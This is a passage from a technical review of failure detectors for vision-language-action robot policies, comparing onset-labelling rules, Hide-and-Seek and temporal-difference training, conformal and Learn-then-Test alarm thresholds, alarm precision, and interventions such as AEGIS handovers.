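\text{Pre-onset:}\quad & y_t = 1 \text{ for } t \le t_{\text{fail}}, \quad \varnothing \text{ after}
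\end{aligned}
$$

Every step of a successful rollout gets the label 0 under all four rules. The window lasts about 2.4 seconds, which is six policy steps for GR00T on LIBERO. For a failed rollout of 50 steps with its onset at step 30 and a window of six steps, the labels are:

| Rule | Steps 1–23 | Steps 24–30 | Steps 31–50 | Steps labelled as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | failure | failure | failure | 50 |
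| Post-onset | normal | failure | failure | 27 |
| Onset | normal | failure | excluded | 7 |
| Pre-onset | failure | failure | excluded | 30 |

SAFE uses the trajectory rule. The post-onset rule roughly corresponds to asking whether the robot is failing now, and FailureSpot, another detector from 2026, also learns from steps after the onset. The onset rule corresponds to asking whether the robot is about to fail. VLA-TuG uses the pre-onset rule, which trains the same outcome forecast as the trajectory rule, but only on steps before the mistake.

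The onset and pre-onset rules exclude the later steps instead of labelling them 0. The pot is already on the table in those steps, so labelling them normal would give the probe contradictory examples.

### What the comparison shows

Podolinsky and colleagues argue that hidden states from after the onset teach a probe what failed rollouts look like, when it needs to learn what comes before a failure. They compared the rules by the area under the early-detection curve, as they did for VLA-TuG's extra heads. A detector whose scores had nothing to do with the outcome would get about 20% on this measure. On unseen tasks the results, in percent, were:

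| Test | Trajectory | Post-onset | Onset | Pre-onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 43.8 | 41.8 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 38.4 | 31.3 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 31.3 | 25.0 | 36.6 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 21.6 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 39.0 |

The LIBERO-10 rows give little evidence about which rule is better. With π0.5, the pre-onset result has a standard deviation of 21 points across the task splits, far more than any difference between the rules. On LIBERO-X, the pre-onset rule does clearly better on new combinations and new skills, but barely better on new tasks. It also does better on seen tasks, with 67 to 68% against 48 to 52% for the trajectory rule.

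These numbers allow a closer test of the argument, because the rules differ in only two respects: the label of the early steps, and whether the steps after the onset count. Averaging the three LIBERO-X rows gives:

| | Later steps labelled as failure | Later steps excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps labelled normal | 24 (post-onset) | 34 (onset) |
| Early steps labelled as failure | 30 (trajectory) | 42 (pre-onset) |

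Excluding the later steps adds 10 points in the upper row and 12 in the lower, as expected from the argument. But labelling the early steps as failure adds another 6 to 8 points, which the argument does not explain. Those early steps may look the same as the start of a successful rollout, and they are the steps that Park and colleagues regard as mislabelled.

One possible explanation is that some failures begin long before they are visible. In 37% of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X, the robot acts on the wrong object, and the mistake becomes apparent after 5.8 seconds on average. If the VLA has misread the instruction, its hidden states could contain the error from the first call. The onset rule labels all but the last 2.4 seconds before the mistake as normal, which would train the probe to ignore that early evidence.

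The probe may instead learn which scenes and instructions tend to end in failure, and the measure would reward it for raising alarms at the first step. The ablation can't distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing successes and failures of the same task from the same starting position would help. A measure that gave no credit for alarms raised before any sign of trouble would also help.

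There is also another possible explanation for why excluding the later steps helps. Failed rollouts usually run to the time limit while successful ones end sooner, so under the trajectory rule the latest steps in the training data come almost entirely from failures. A probe can then lower its loss by raising the score as time passes, which produces alarms after the onset. Excluding the later steps makes this much less effective at lowering the loss. The results therefore support excluding these steps more strongly than they support the reason Podolinsky and colleagues give for doing so.

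The pre-onset rule also leaves the probe untrained on the moments after a mistake, so its score might fall just when the pot is lying on the table. The early-detection measure can't capture this problem. It matters little to someone who wants to correct the robot before the mistake, but an operator would still want to hear about a failure that the probe had missed.

The ranking is different for predicting the type of failure. At its first alarm, the trajectory version predicts the correct type more often than the pre-onset version does at its own, both on unseen combinations (30% against 23%) and on unseen skills (27% against 20%). This is probably because the trajectory version's alarms come later. When both versions predict at the true onset, the pre-onset version is slightly more accurate.

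### Who decides when the failure began

Three of the four rules require an onset for every failed rollout in the training data. Gu and colleagues marked onsets by hand, but used them only to judge how early SAFE's alarms come.

Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to label failures for training, at a cost of about a cent per failed rollout. Gemini first processes the whole video and returns a type of failure and an approximate time. It then processes a slowed clip around that time and picks the first frame at which the mistake is apparent. If the robot is just too slow, the onset of failure is set to the end of the rollout.

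Often a failed rollout has no single mistake, and Gemini has to estimate when a human operator would take over. Freezing, hovering or repeating the same movement accounts for 12% of the failures on the real arm, 14% on LIBERO-X and 25 to 30% on LIBERO-10. Podolinsky and colleagues report no comparison between Gemini's estimates and human judgements.

Park and colleagues did compare their own annotations, which come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with human judgments. Four researchers watched 76 failed rollouts with GPT-5.2's failure onset marked on the video, and agreed with it in 90.7% of their 304 ratings. All four agreed on 75% of the rollouts, and they never all disagreed with GPT-5.2. This is encouraging, but the raters saw the model's answer before judging it and could accept small offsets. People who had to find the onset themselves might have chosen moments several seconds apart.

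The two groups also gave their models different definitions of failure. GPT-5.2 was instructed to mark the first irreversible mistake, or the point at which the robot's behavior is clearly beyond recovery and nothing is correcting it. If a robot misses a grasp, tries three more times and then knocks the object off the table, Gemini could mark the first miss under its instructions, while GPT-5.2 could mark the fall. These onsets could easily be ten seconds apart.

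A simulator records the position of every object, so it could date some failures exactly, such as a pot leaving the gripper. Both groups nevertheless dated their simulated failures from video. The simulator's record could not entirely replace the video model, because it would not show when a person would have given up on a hesitating robot.

To test how much the failure onset matters for evaluation, Podolinsky and colleagues moved it one and two seconds later without retraining. On the unseen tasks of LIBERO-X, the two-second delay raised VLA-TuG's area by only 2.1 to 2.4 points. Detectors that raise late alarms can gain much more. STAC, which compares sampled action chunks, rose from 36% to 53% on LIBERO-10 with π0.5. Because this check delays every onset in the test data equally, it does not show what happens when individual training onsets are wrong.

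### Hide-and-Seek: finding the failing moments from the outcome

Park and colleagues train their probe, Hide-and-Seek, without onset labels. They treat each rollout as a bag of examples, as in multiple-instance learning, where only the bag is labelled and the examples responsible for that label must be inferred. Their LSTM outputs scores between 0 and 1, and its training loss has two parts.

The inter-trajectory loss compares failed rollouts with successful ones. For a failed rollout $i$ and a successful rollout $j$ in the same training batch, it uses only the highest score in each:

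$$L_{\text{inter}} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\max\Big(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_{i,t} + \max_t s_{j,t}\Big),$$

where $|D_f|$ is the number of failed rollouts and $m_r$ is the margin by which the failed rollout's peak should exceed the successful one's. The loss doesn't specify where in the failed rollout the peak should be. In a successful rollout it lowers the score at the most suspicious moment, such as a hesitation from which the robot recovers.

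The intra-trajectory loss works within a single failed rollout. It takes the step with the sharpest rise in the score as a stand-in for the onset, $\hat t_i = \arg\max_t (s_{i,t} - s_{i,t-1})$, and compares the average score from that step onwards with the average before it:

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_i \max\Big(0,\; m_o - \bar s_i^{\text{ after}} + \bar s_i^{\text{ before}}\Big), \qquad L = L_{\text{inter}} + \lambda L_{\text{intra}}.$$

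Suppose a failed rollout has the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. With $m_r = 1$, the pair adds 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5 to the inter-trajectory loss. The failed rollout's scores rise most sharply at step 4. They average 0.5 from that step onwards and 0.13 before it, so with $m_o = 0.5$ the rollout adds 0.13 to the intra-trajectory loss. Training raises the scores from step 4 onwards, including the final 0.1, and lowers the first three.

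Training on the stand-in onset is circular, because the onset comes from the probe's own scores, which are meaningless at the start of training. Park and colleagues therefore use only the inter-trajectory loss for the first 50 of 300 passes through the data. On LIBERO-10, the intra-trajectory loss alone gives a balanced accuracy of 58% with OpenVLA and 60% with π0. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so guessing gives 50%.) Most of the benefit comes from the inter-trajectory loss, which compares the peaks. It reaches 83% and 86% alone, and the two losses together reach 84% and 89%.

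On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek has a higher balanced accuracy than both versions of SAFE in every test:

| Test | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 69% | 78% | 83% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 61% | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 48% | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 60% | 88% | 97% |

Each result from the real arm comes from 40 rollouts of a single held-out task, so its exact size deserves little weight, though the consistent direction of the results is more convincing.

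To isolate the effect of the labels, Park and colleagues also trained the same LSTM with a margin loss on every step, giving each step the label of its rollout. Averaged over seen and unseen tasks, this version scored 19 points below Hide-and-Seek for both OpenVLA and π0. SAFE-MLP labels every step in the same way but scores only 4 to 5 points below Hide-and-Seek on the same average, while SAFE-LSTM scores 16 to 20 points below. The harm from label noise therefore depends heavily on the network and its loss, possibly because SAFE-MLP's loss is an absolute distance, which is less sensitive than cross-entropy to a minority of contradictory labels.

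On average, the stand-in onset comes 42% of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts and 47% of the way through π0's, close to the 40% and 48% for GPT-5.2's annotated onsets. These averages can hide large errors in individual rollouts, since early and late guesses cancel out. Better evidence for the stand-in is that training with the annotated onsets instead made little difference for OpenVLA (84% against 83% on unseen tasks). For π0, the annotated onsets gave 92% against 89% on unseen tasks but did worse on seen ones.

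Another experiment suggests that the scores depend on more than the difficulty of the task. Park and colleagues had π0 propose several action chunks at each call and executed the one with the lowest failure score, which raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. The candidates shared the same task and images, so this small gain comes from differences between the actions.

Hide-and-Seek trains its scores to be low before the mistake and high after it, the same pattern as the post-onset rule, which did worst in the LIBERO-X ablation. Different measures of success explain at least part of this conflict. Balanced accuracy credits an alarm at any point in a failed rollout, while Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms at or before the onset. On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek's alarms come before the annotated onset by an average of only 2% of the rollout's length for OpenVLA and 5% for π0,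 so many probably come after it. The two probes also take their inputs from different parts of the VLA. Podolinsky and colleagues cite Hide-and-Seek but did not run it, so it is unclear how it would do on their measure.

### Temporal-difference targets

It is also possible to keep the forecast of the outcome as the goal and make its training targets less noisy. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, do this with a method from reinforcement learning. They predict success, but the same method in terms of the failure score is:

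$$\text{target}_t = s_{t+1} \;\text{ for } t < T, \qquad \text{target}_T = y.$$

Only the prediction at the last step is trained directly on the outcome $y$. Each earlier prediction is trained to match the prediction at the next step, so information about the outcome spreads backwards through the rollout.

Suppose a pot hangs loosely in the gripper at call 18, but the robot finishes the task by luck. SAFE labels call 17 as 0 because the rollout succeeded. The temporal-difference target for call 17 is the probe's score at call 18, which might be 0.7 because most loosely held pots in other training rollouts fell. This one success then has much less influence on what the probe learns about call 17.

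With enough data, both kinds of target lead to the same score. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts with a given history fail, the expected squared error of a score $s$ is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2,$$

which is smallest at $s = p$. For $p = 0.7$, a score of 0.7 gives an error of 0.21, while a score of 1 gives 0.30. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call the average of this error at a given step the sequential Brier score. They show that the best possible predictor of success is the policy's value function, which is reinforcement learning's term for the expected future reward (here, the chance of success). The advantage of temporal-difference targets is that they vary less between similar rollouts. Their drawback is that mistakes spread too: a wrong score at call 18 becomes a wrong target for call 17.

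Over 21 random splits of the tasks, probes trained on temporal-difference targets had consistently lower sequential Brier scores on unseen tasks than probes trained with cross-entropy on the final outcome. This held even with SAFE's own hidden states as input. A lower Brier score does not by itself show that alarms improve, because it can come from more realistic probabilities as well as from better separation of failures and successes. However, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also report the best early detection with these targets, on LIBERO and on a real arm. Probes that used only the VLA's action probabilities matched or beat SAFE on the Brier score, so the choice of target may matter as much as access to the hidden states, at least for VLAs such as OpenVLA that output action probabilities.

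These targets don't need a failure onset, but the score should still jump at a decisive mistake. Before the pot falls, the score averages over rollouts in which it stays in the gripper and rollouts in which it falls. Afterwards, the average includes only rollouts in which it fell. The score doesn't jump this way when failure is likely from the beginning. If a robot nearly always fails at a task, its score should be high at the first call, before it has made a mistake.

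## Turning the score into an alarm: thresholds, guarantees and false alarms

No failure score has a natural cut-off. A SAFE-LSTM score of 0.5 can correspond to a 15% chance of failure, and SAFE-MLP's score is a running total, so it can pass 0.5 in a long successful rollout. Researchers therefore choose the threshold from a calibration set of labelled rollouts that the probe was not trained on.

They first choose an acceptable false-positive rate, $\alpha$. A successful rollout counts as a false positive if the alarm goes off at even one step. Zhu and colleagues count false positives the same way. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, study the steps before a failure. In that setting, the number of warnings per clean rollout is another natural measure.

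### SAFE's time-varying threshold

Gu and colleagues use functional conformal prediction, which treats the whole series of scores in a rollout as one object. They use only the successful rollouts in the calibration set. From these they compute the mean score at each step, $\mu_t$, and a width, $w_t$, which is larger at steps where the scores vary more. They choose a width that reflects ordinary variation, so that one very odd success doesn't inflate it.

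What remains is to decide how many widths above the mean the threshold should lie. For each calibration success $i$, one finds the largest excess over the mean, measured in widths:

$$D_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t}-\mu_t}{w_t}.$$

One then sorts the $n$ values and takes the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Calling this value $q$, the threshold at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,w_t.$$

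Suppose the mean scores at three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the widths are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. A calibration success with scores 0.1, 0.35 and 0.3 is furthest above the mean at step 2, by 1.5 widths, so its $D_i$ is 1.5. With 19 calibration successes and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18, so $q$ is the second-highest of the 19 values. If $q$ is 2, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. A score of 0.45 then raises an alarm at step 2 but not at step 3.

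A time-varying threshold suits SAFE-MLP's running total in particular, because a constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms at the end of a long successful run would be far too high near the beginning.

The guarantee is that a new success stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This follows from ranking alone. If the new success is of the same kind as the 19 others, its own $D$ is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, and it exceeds the 18th smallest calibration value only from the top two. That happens 10% of the time. (Strictly, the mean and the widths should come from different successes than the ones that set $q$. Otherwise, the calibration rollouts are compared with a mean that they helped to form, and the new one is not.)

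The guarantee covers the whole rollout, which is much more demanding than a limit on each step. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) instead aims for a false-alarm rate of 10% per step. If a rollout had 20 independent steps, 88% of successful rollouts would raise at least one false alarm. Neighbouring steps are strongly correlated, so the real figure should be lower, but Chen rightly claims no guarantee for whole rollouts.

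### What the guarantee leaves out

SAFE sets its threshold using only successful rollouts, so its guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the probe misses. A probe that output random numbers would also satisfy the guarantee, raising alarms in about 10% of successful rollouts and about 10% of failed ones.

The rate is also an average over tasks. With seven tasks in equal proportion and $\alpha = 0.1$, a false-positive rate of 40% on one task and 5% on each of the other six would satisfy the guarantee. An operator who mostly runs that one task would see a false-positive rate well above 10%.

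More seriously, the ranking argument needs exchangeability, which means that swapping the new success with any calibration success would not change the probabilities. This plausibly holds for rollouts of the same mix of tasks, but not for a success on a new task, because the probe may give all rollouts of that task higher scores, including the successful ones. As Gu and colleagues acknowledge, they have no guarantee on unseen tasks, the case that motivates SAFE, because they calibrate on seen ones. On unseen tasks, SAFE's false-positive rate stays close to $\alpha$ for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for π0 in SimplerEnv, but exceeds $\alpha$ on the other three benchmarks. None of the competing detectors keeps to $\alpha$ on all five either.

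A smaller problem affects even seen tasks. Gu and colleagues compute the threshold from the same held-out rollouts that they used to tune SAFE, so new successes will tend to score a little higher than the successes in those rollouts and push the false alarm rate above $\alpha$. The effect is probably modest because the tuning compared a few hundred settings at most, but nobody has measured it. Podolinsky and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating on separate rollouts. They use 65% of the rollouts of seen tasks for training, 15% for validation, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

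The mismatch with new tasks is harder to remove. One approach, used in *SAFECAST* (2026), is to make the calibration set more varied by adding rollouts with altered images or instructions.

### A simpler rule and its minimum number of successes

A constant threshold is simpler to compute. Each successful calibration rollout has a highest score, $M_i = \max_t s_{i,t}$. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, with the same $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as before. The same ranking argument gives the same guarantee.

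Podolinsky and colleagues use this rule for VLA-TuG in their main comparison of detectors. On their real arm it runs into a limit, because each calibration set has only 12 to 14 successes. With 13 successes and $\alpha = 0.05$,

$$k = \lceil 14 \times 0.95 \rceil = \lceil 13.3 \rceil = 14,$$

and there is no 14th smallest of 13 numbers. The threshold is then infinite, and the alarm never goes off. The strictest rate that 13 successes can support is 1/14, or about 7%, with the threshold at the highest of the 13 maxima. A rate of 5% needs at least 19 successes, and 1% needs 99. SAFE's function-valued threshold has the same limit, since it uses the same $k$, but on LIBERO-10 Gu and colleagues have 140 rollouts for calibration. At the policies' overall success rates, that gives about 119 successes for π0 and 75 for OpenVLA.

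Small calibration sets have another drawback. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, so the false-positive rate for a particular set can be higher. With the threshold at the highest of 13 maxima, the average false-positive rate is 7%. But there is a $0.9^{13}$, or 25%, chance that the maxima of all 13 successes fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which would give the alarm a false-positive rate above 10%.

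On VLA-TuG's scores, the constant threshold works better than the time-varying one. Podolinsky and colleagues applied both to the same probe on the seen tasks of LIBERO-X. With a target of 20%, the false-positive rates were similar (19% for the constant threshold and 18% for the time-varying one), but the constant threshold caught 73% of failures at or before the onset, compared with 54% for the time-varying one. One possible reason is that VLA-TuG can give high scores from the first step, and a band that is wide at the beginning would not flag them. The result may well not carry over to SAFE-MLP.

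### Learn-then-Test: bounding false alarms and missed failures together

Podolinsky and colleagues also wanted a guarantee about failures, so they used Learn-then-Test, a statistical method by Angelopoulos and colleagues for finding settings that meet several error targets at once. The user chooses a maximum false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a minimum early detection rate $\beta$, which counts late alarms as misses.

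The method goes through a grid of 181 candidate thresholds and treats each as a hypothesis to be tested. The starting assumption is that the threshold violates at least one target, and the calibration data have to make this implausible. Let $a$ be the number of the $n_s$ calibration successes with an alarm, and $m$ the number of the $n_f$ calibration failures without an early one. The two p-values are

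$$p_{\text{alarm}} = P\big(\text{Bin}(n_s,\alpha)\le a\big), \qquad p_{\text{miss}} = P\big(\text{Bin}(n_f,1-\beta)\le m\big),$$

where Bin stands for a binomial count, such as the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The first is the probability of seeing so few false alarms if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$, and the second does the same for misses. A threshold passes only if the larger of the two is small enough.

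The more thresholds are tested, the more likely one is to pass by luck, so each test has to be stricter. Podolinsky and colleagues start at 40 points on the grid and test upward from each until a threshold fails. They divide a total error risk of 10% by 40, which allows 0.0025 for each starting point. With probability at least 90%, every threshold that passes then meets both targets on exchangeable rollouts. They choose the passing threshold with the highest early detection rate on the calibration set. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

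Their LIBERO-X runs typically use a calibration set of 80 successes and 100 failures. For a false-positive target of 20%, a threshold passes if it raises alarms in at most 6 of the 80 successes, or 7.5%. With 7 alarms, the p-value is 0.005, which is too high to pass. For an early-detection target of 35%, the same threshold must catch at least 50 of the 100 failures early. To give 90% certainty, the probe therefore has to beat both targets by a wide margin on the calibration set.

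This isn't possible on the real arm, which has only 13 calibration successes. Even if none of them raised an alarm, the lowest false-positive target that could pass would be about 37%. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore tested the method only on LIBERO-X.

### Fourteen runs on LIBERO-X

Of their 14 runs, three hold out individual tasks, three hold out new combinations and eight hold out a whole skill. For each false-positive target, Podolinsky and colleagues searched for the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs. On rollouts of seen tasks, both targets then held in every certified run. On unseen tasks the results were:

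| False-positive target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | False-positive target met | Early-detection target met | Same false-positive target, constant threshold | Same false-positive target, SAFE's band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none possible | 0 of 14 | – | – | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
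| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Podolinsky and colleagues summarize this by saying that the bounds stay valid in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for the alternatives. The 86% is 6 of the 7 certified runs, out of 14 runs in total. The 21% leaves out two higher results. The constant threshold was valid in 7 of 14 runs at a 10% target, where Learn-then-Test certified no runs, and SAFE's band was valid in 4 of 14 at a 15% target. The runs also overlap, because only the eight that hold out a skill are tested on different tasks from one another.

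Even so, the difference at most targets is large, because Learn-then-Test sets more cautious thresholds. With a target of 20%, its average false-positive rate on seen tasks was 10%, compared with 19% for the constant threshold. The constant threshold is designed to match the target rate on average, so it should exceed the target in nearly half of all runs. On seen tasks it met the target in 57 to 71% of runs, which is normal for a rule of this kind that works correctly.

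One can check this by giving the constant threshold a stricter target. On unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test with a 20% target averaged 15.5% false alarms and 37% early detection, while the constant threshold with a 10% target averaged 15.6% and 35%. With targets of 30% for Learn-then-Test and 15% for the constant threshold, both averaged about 25% false alarms and 51% early detection. The averages cover different sets of runs, but it looks as though an engineer could get much the same alarm by using the constant threshold with half the target.

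Learn-then-Test does add a statement about missed failures, and it returns no threshold when the probe isn't good enough. This is useful because the other rules always return a threshold if there are enough successes, however poor the probe. We can learn little from how often Learn-then-Test returned no threshold here, though, because Podolinsky and colleagues raised the early-detection target until only about half the runs still passed, so their search partly determined that number. The 90% certainty also strictly applies only to a pair of targets chosen in advance.

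None of these methods guarantees its target false-positive rate on unseen tasks. With a 20% target, the constant threshold's false-positive rate rose from 19% on seen tasks to 37% on unseen ones. Learn-then-Test starts with a lower rate, so the rate can rise further before exceeding the target, but its guarantee is based only on seen tasks.

### How often an alarm is right

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely the robot is to fail. Gu and colleagues write that when the score leaves the band, one can declare a failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$". The guarantee limits how often successful runs raise an alarm. The phrase is easy to misread as the probability that an alarm is right, which also depends on how common failures are.

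Podolinsky and colleagues make the dependence explicit using Bayes' rule. If a fraction $f$ of rollouts fail, the early detection rate is at least $\beta$ and the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) \;\ge\; \frac{f\beta}{f\beta+(1-f)\alpha}.$$

VLA-TuG can achieve roughly $\beta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ on unseen tasks. In LIBERO-X, 58% of GR00T's rollouts fail. At these rates, 1,000 rollouts would include 580 failures, 232 of which raise an early alarm, and 420 successes, 84 of which raise a false alarm. At least 232 of the 316 alarms, or 73%, would therefore be correct.

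Now suppose the same probe monitors a robot that fails 5% of the time. Of 1,000 rollouts, 50 fail, and 20 of those trigger an early alarm. But 20% of the 950 successes also trigger one, producing 190 false alarms. Only 20 of the 210 alarms, about 10%, are correct. At π0's failure rate of 15% on LIBERO-10, 26% would be correct.

These are lower bounds, because an alarm raised after the onset still correctly predicts the outcome. Counting those late alarms makes little difference when failures are rare. Even if the probe caught all 50 failures, 79% of its alarms would be false.

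The remedy is a much lower false-positive rate. If $\beta$ stayed at 0.4, $\alpha$ would have to be about 2% for half the alarms to be right at a 5% failure rate. The constant threshold needs at least 47 calibration successes for that, and Learn-then-Test, with the settings above, needs about 280 with no false alarms among them. A stricter threshold would also catch fewer failures early, so $\beta$ would fall below 0.4.

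The test suites behind the published results contain many failures, partly by design. On LIBERO-X, an average of 62 to 86% of alarms on unseen tasks were correct, depending on the rule and the target. This share should be much lower when the same probe runs on a robot that rarely fails.

The failure rate also has to be estimated, and it can drift. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using a moving average over recent rollouts. However, once alarms trigger interventions, the operator can't see how the interrupted rollouts would have ended. To keep the estimate accurate, the operator would have to let some alarms pass without acting on them, which is reasonable when a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone, as in sorting toys, but not when the robot is holding a knife.

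### What to do after an alarm

Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what they set off. Let $r$ be the chance that the intervention rescues a rollout that would have failed, and $d$ the chance that it spoils one that would have succeeded. Intervening raises the overall success rate only if

$$f \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot r \;>\; (1-f)\cdot \text{FPR}\cdot d,$$

where TPR is the share of failures with an alarm and FPR the share of successes with one. With an alarm rate of 40% on failures and 20% on successes, and a robot that fails 5% of the time, $r$ must be at least 9.5 times as large as $d$. If the robot fails 58% of the time, it is enough for $r$ to be a bit more than a third of $d$.

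Gu and colleagues envisage that an alarm either aborts the rollout or calls in a human monitor, who takes over. Aborting can't rescue a failing rollout, and it spoils any rollout that would have succeeded. It can still save time or prevent damage, so it should be judged on those measures rather than on the success rate. A person who checks the robot before acting spoils very few successes, so false alarms do much less harm, but they still take up the person's attention. At 200 rollouts a day, a 5% failure rate and a 20% false-positive rate, the person would get 38 false alarms a day and about 4 early warnings of real failures, and might soon stop checking.

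Podolinsky and colleagues try an automatic correction. When VLA-TuG's score crosses the threshold, they pause the policy, choose an intervention according to the predicted type of failure and then let the policy resume. In simulation they use three simple rules:

- If the probe predicts a wrong target or a bad placement, they move the hand a short way towards the destination.
- If it predicts a failed grasp, they move the hand sideways, at right angles to its recent motion.
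- For any other type, the policy plans again from where it is.

In one example, GR00T would have put a mug on the table instead of on the shelf, but succeeds after the correction. On the real arm, a nudge helps the gripper find a mushroom that it otherwise misses. These are selected demonstrations. Podolinsky and colleagues write in their abstract that steering improves task success, but they give no success rates with and without steering, and they list the lack of an evaluation among their limitations. The choice of correction is also unreliable. At the first alarm on the unseen tasks of LIBERO-X, the probe predicts the right type of failure 20 to 26% of the time (averaged over types), against 14% for guessing.

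π0 gained four points when Park and colleagues used failure scores to choose between action chunks, though their method uses no alarm. Chen cites two other systems with gains, including Pre-VLA, which has the same policy propose new actions and gained 6.8 percentage points.

Chen's own experiment is the most direct test of acting on a probe's alarm. AEGIS monitors SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, and hands control to π0.5, which is about nine times as large, when the probe's score crosses the threshold. The larger model keeps control for at least three action chunks. Chen ran 700 simulated episodes on LIBERO-Spatial, another suite of LIBERO tasks, and repeated each from the same starting position under several strategies:

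| Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | 7.7% |
| Larger model takes over at moments chosen without the probe, for a similar share of steps | 9.6% |
| Larger model takes over at random moments | 11.0% |
| Larger model takes over when the probe raises an alarm | 15.6% |
| Small model goes back to an earlier point and tries again | 20.5% |
| Larger model all the time | 36.0% |

Handing over when the probe raised an alarm doubled the success rate and worked better than handing over at other moments, so the timing of the alarms is informative. The size of that advantage is less certain. The simulator doesn't always give the same outcome twice, and when Chen redrew the outcomes from repeated runs, the median advantage over the two controls fell to about half, though it never disappeared. The weak model also did better by going back to an earlier point and retrying than by handing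 over to the stronger one, which weakens the case for handovers. But going back may be much easier in a simulator than on a real table, where the robot can't undo breaking a cup.

Chen's preprint reports only simulation results, and Chen does not explain why success rates were much lower in the main experiment than in a pilot on the same suite. SmolVLA's rate fell from about 33% to 7.7%, and the larger model's fell from about 95% to 36%.

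The low success rate also makes the intervention look better than it is. The handovers rescued 65 of the 646 episodes that the small model fails alone (10%), but spoiled 10 of the 54 in which it succeeds (19%). The total improved only because there were so few successes to spoil. At the same rates, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would drop to 74%, and handovers would help only a policy that fails in more than about 65% of its attempts. These are rough estimates, since the spoiling rate rests on just 54 episodes and both rates would surely change with a better policy. Chen acknowledges the danger and cites a study of language models in which a very accurate failure predictor (ROC-AUC 94%) lowered task success by 26 points, because the interventions it triggered disrupted attempts that would have succeeded.

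## Detection results on familiar and unseen tasks

The number of failures an alarm can catch at a given false-positive rate depends on how well the scores separate failed rollouts from successful ones. Gu and colleagues measured this separation for SAFE on seen and unseen tasks, in four simulated settings and on a real robot arm.

### SAFE's experiments

Three of the simulated settings use LIBERO-10, with OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 as the policies. OpenVLA succeeds in 54% of its attempts, π0-FAST in 60% and π0 in 85%. Each of the three random splits has 140 rollouts of seen tasks and 150 of unseen ones for testing the probe.

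The fourth setting is SimplerEnv, with an independent reproduction of π0 that consists of two models, one for each robot. The two models' hidden states are not comparable, so Gu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each robot and averaged the results. Each robot has four tasks, with 100 rollouts per task, and the policy's success rate ranges from 40% (putting an apple in a drawer) to 88% (putting an eggplant in a basket). Gu and colleagues left out picking up a Coke can because the policy almost never fails at it (98% success).

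π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, such as closing a door and unfolding a cloth. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and held out three tasks in each of five random splits. The equal numbers don't reflect how often the robot fails, but ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the failure rate. Each test set of unseen tasks has 90 failures, about four times as many as π0 produces on three LIBERO-10 tasks.

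All rollouts of a real-arm task have the same length, but in LIBERO successful rollouts end early, so a detector could identify failures by length alone. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one and use the highest score up to that point. The cut also makes the test harder, since a failure that begins after it can't affect the score.

### What training a network adds

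Gu and colleagues compared SAFE with 17 other detectors. The most informative of these are distance scores, which use no neural network of their own. If $E_{\text{succ}}$ and $E_{\text{fail}}$ are the stored hidden states from successful and failed training rollouts, the failure score is the difference between two distances:

$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}}).$$

If a new hidden state is at distance 3 from the successes and 1 from the failures, its score is 2. A state close to the successes and far from the failures gets a negative score.

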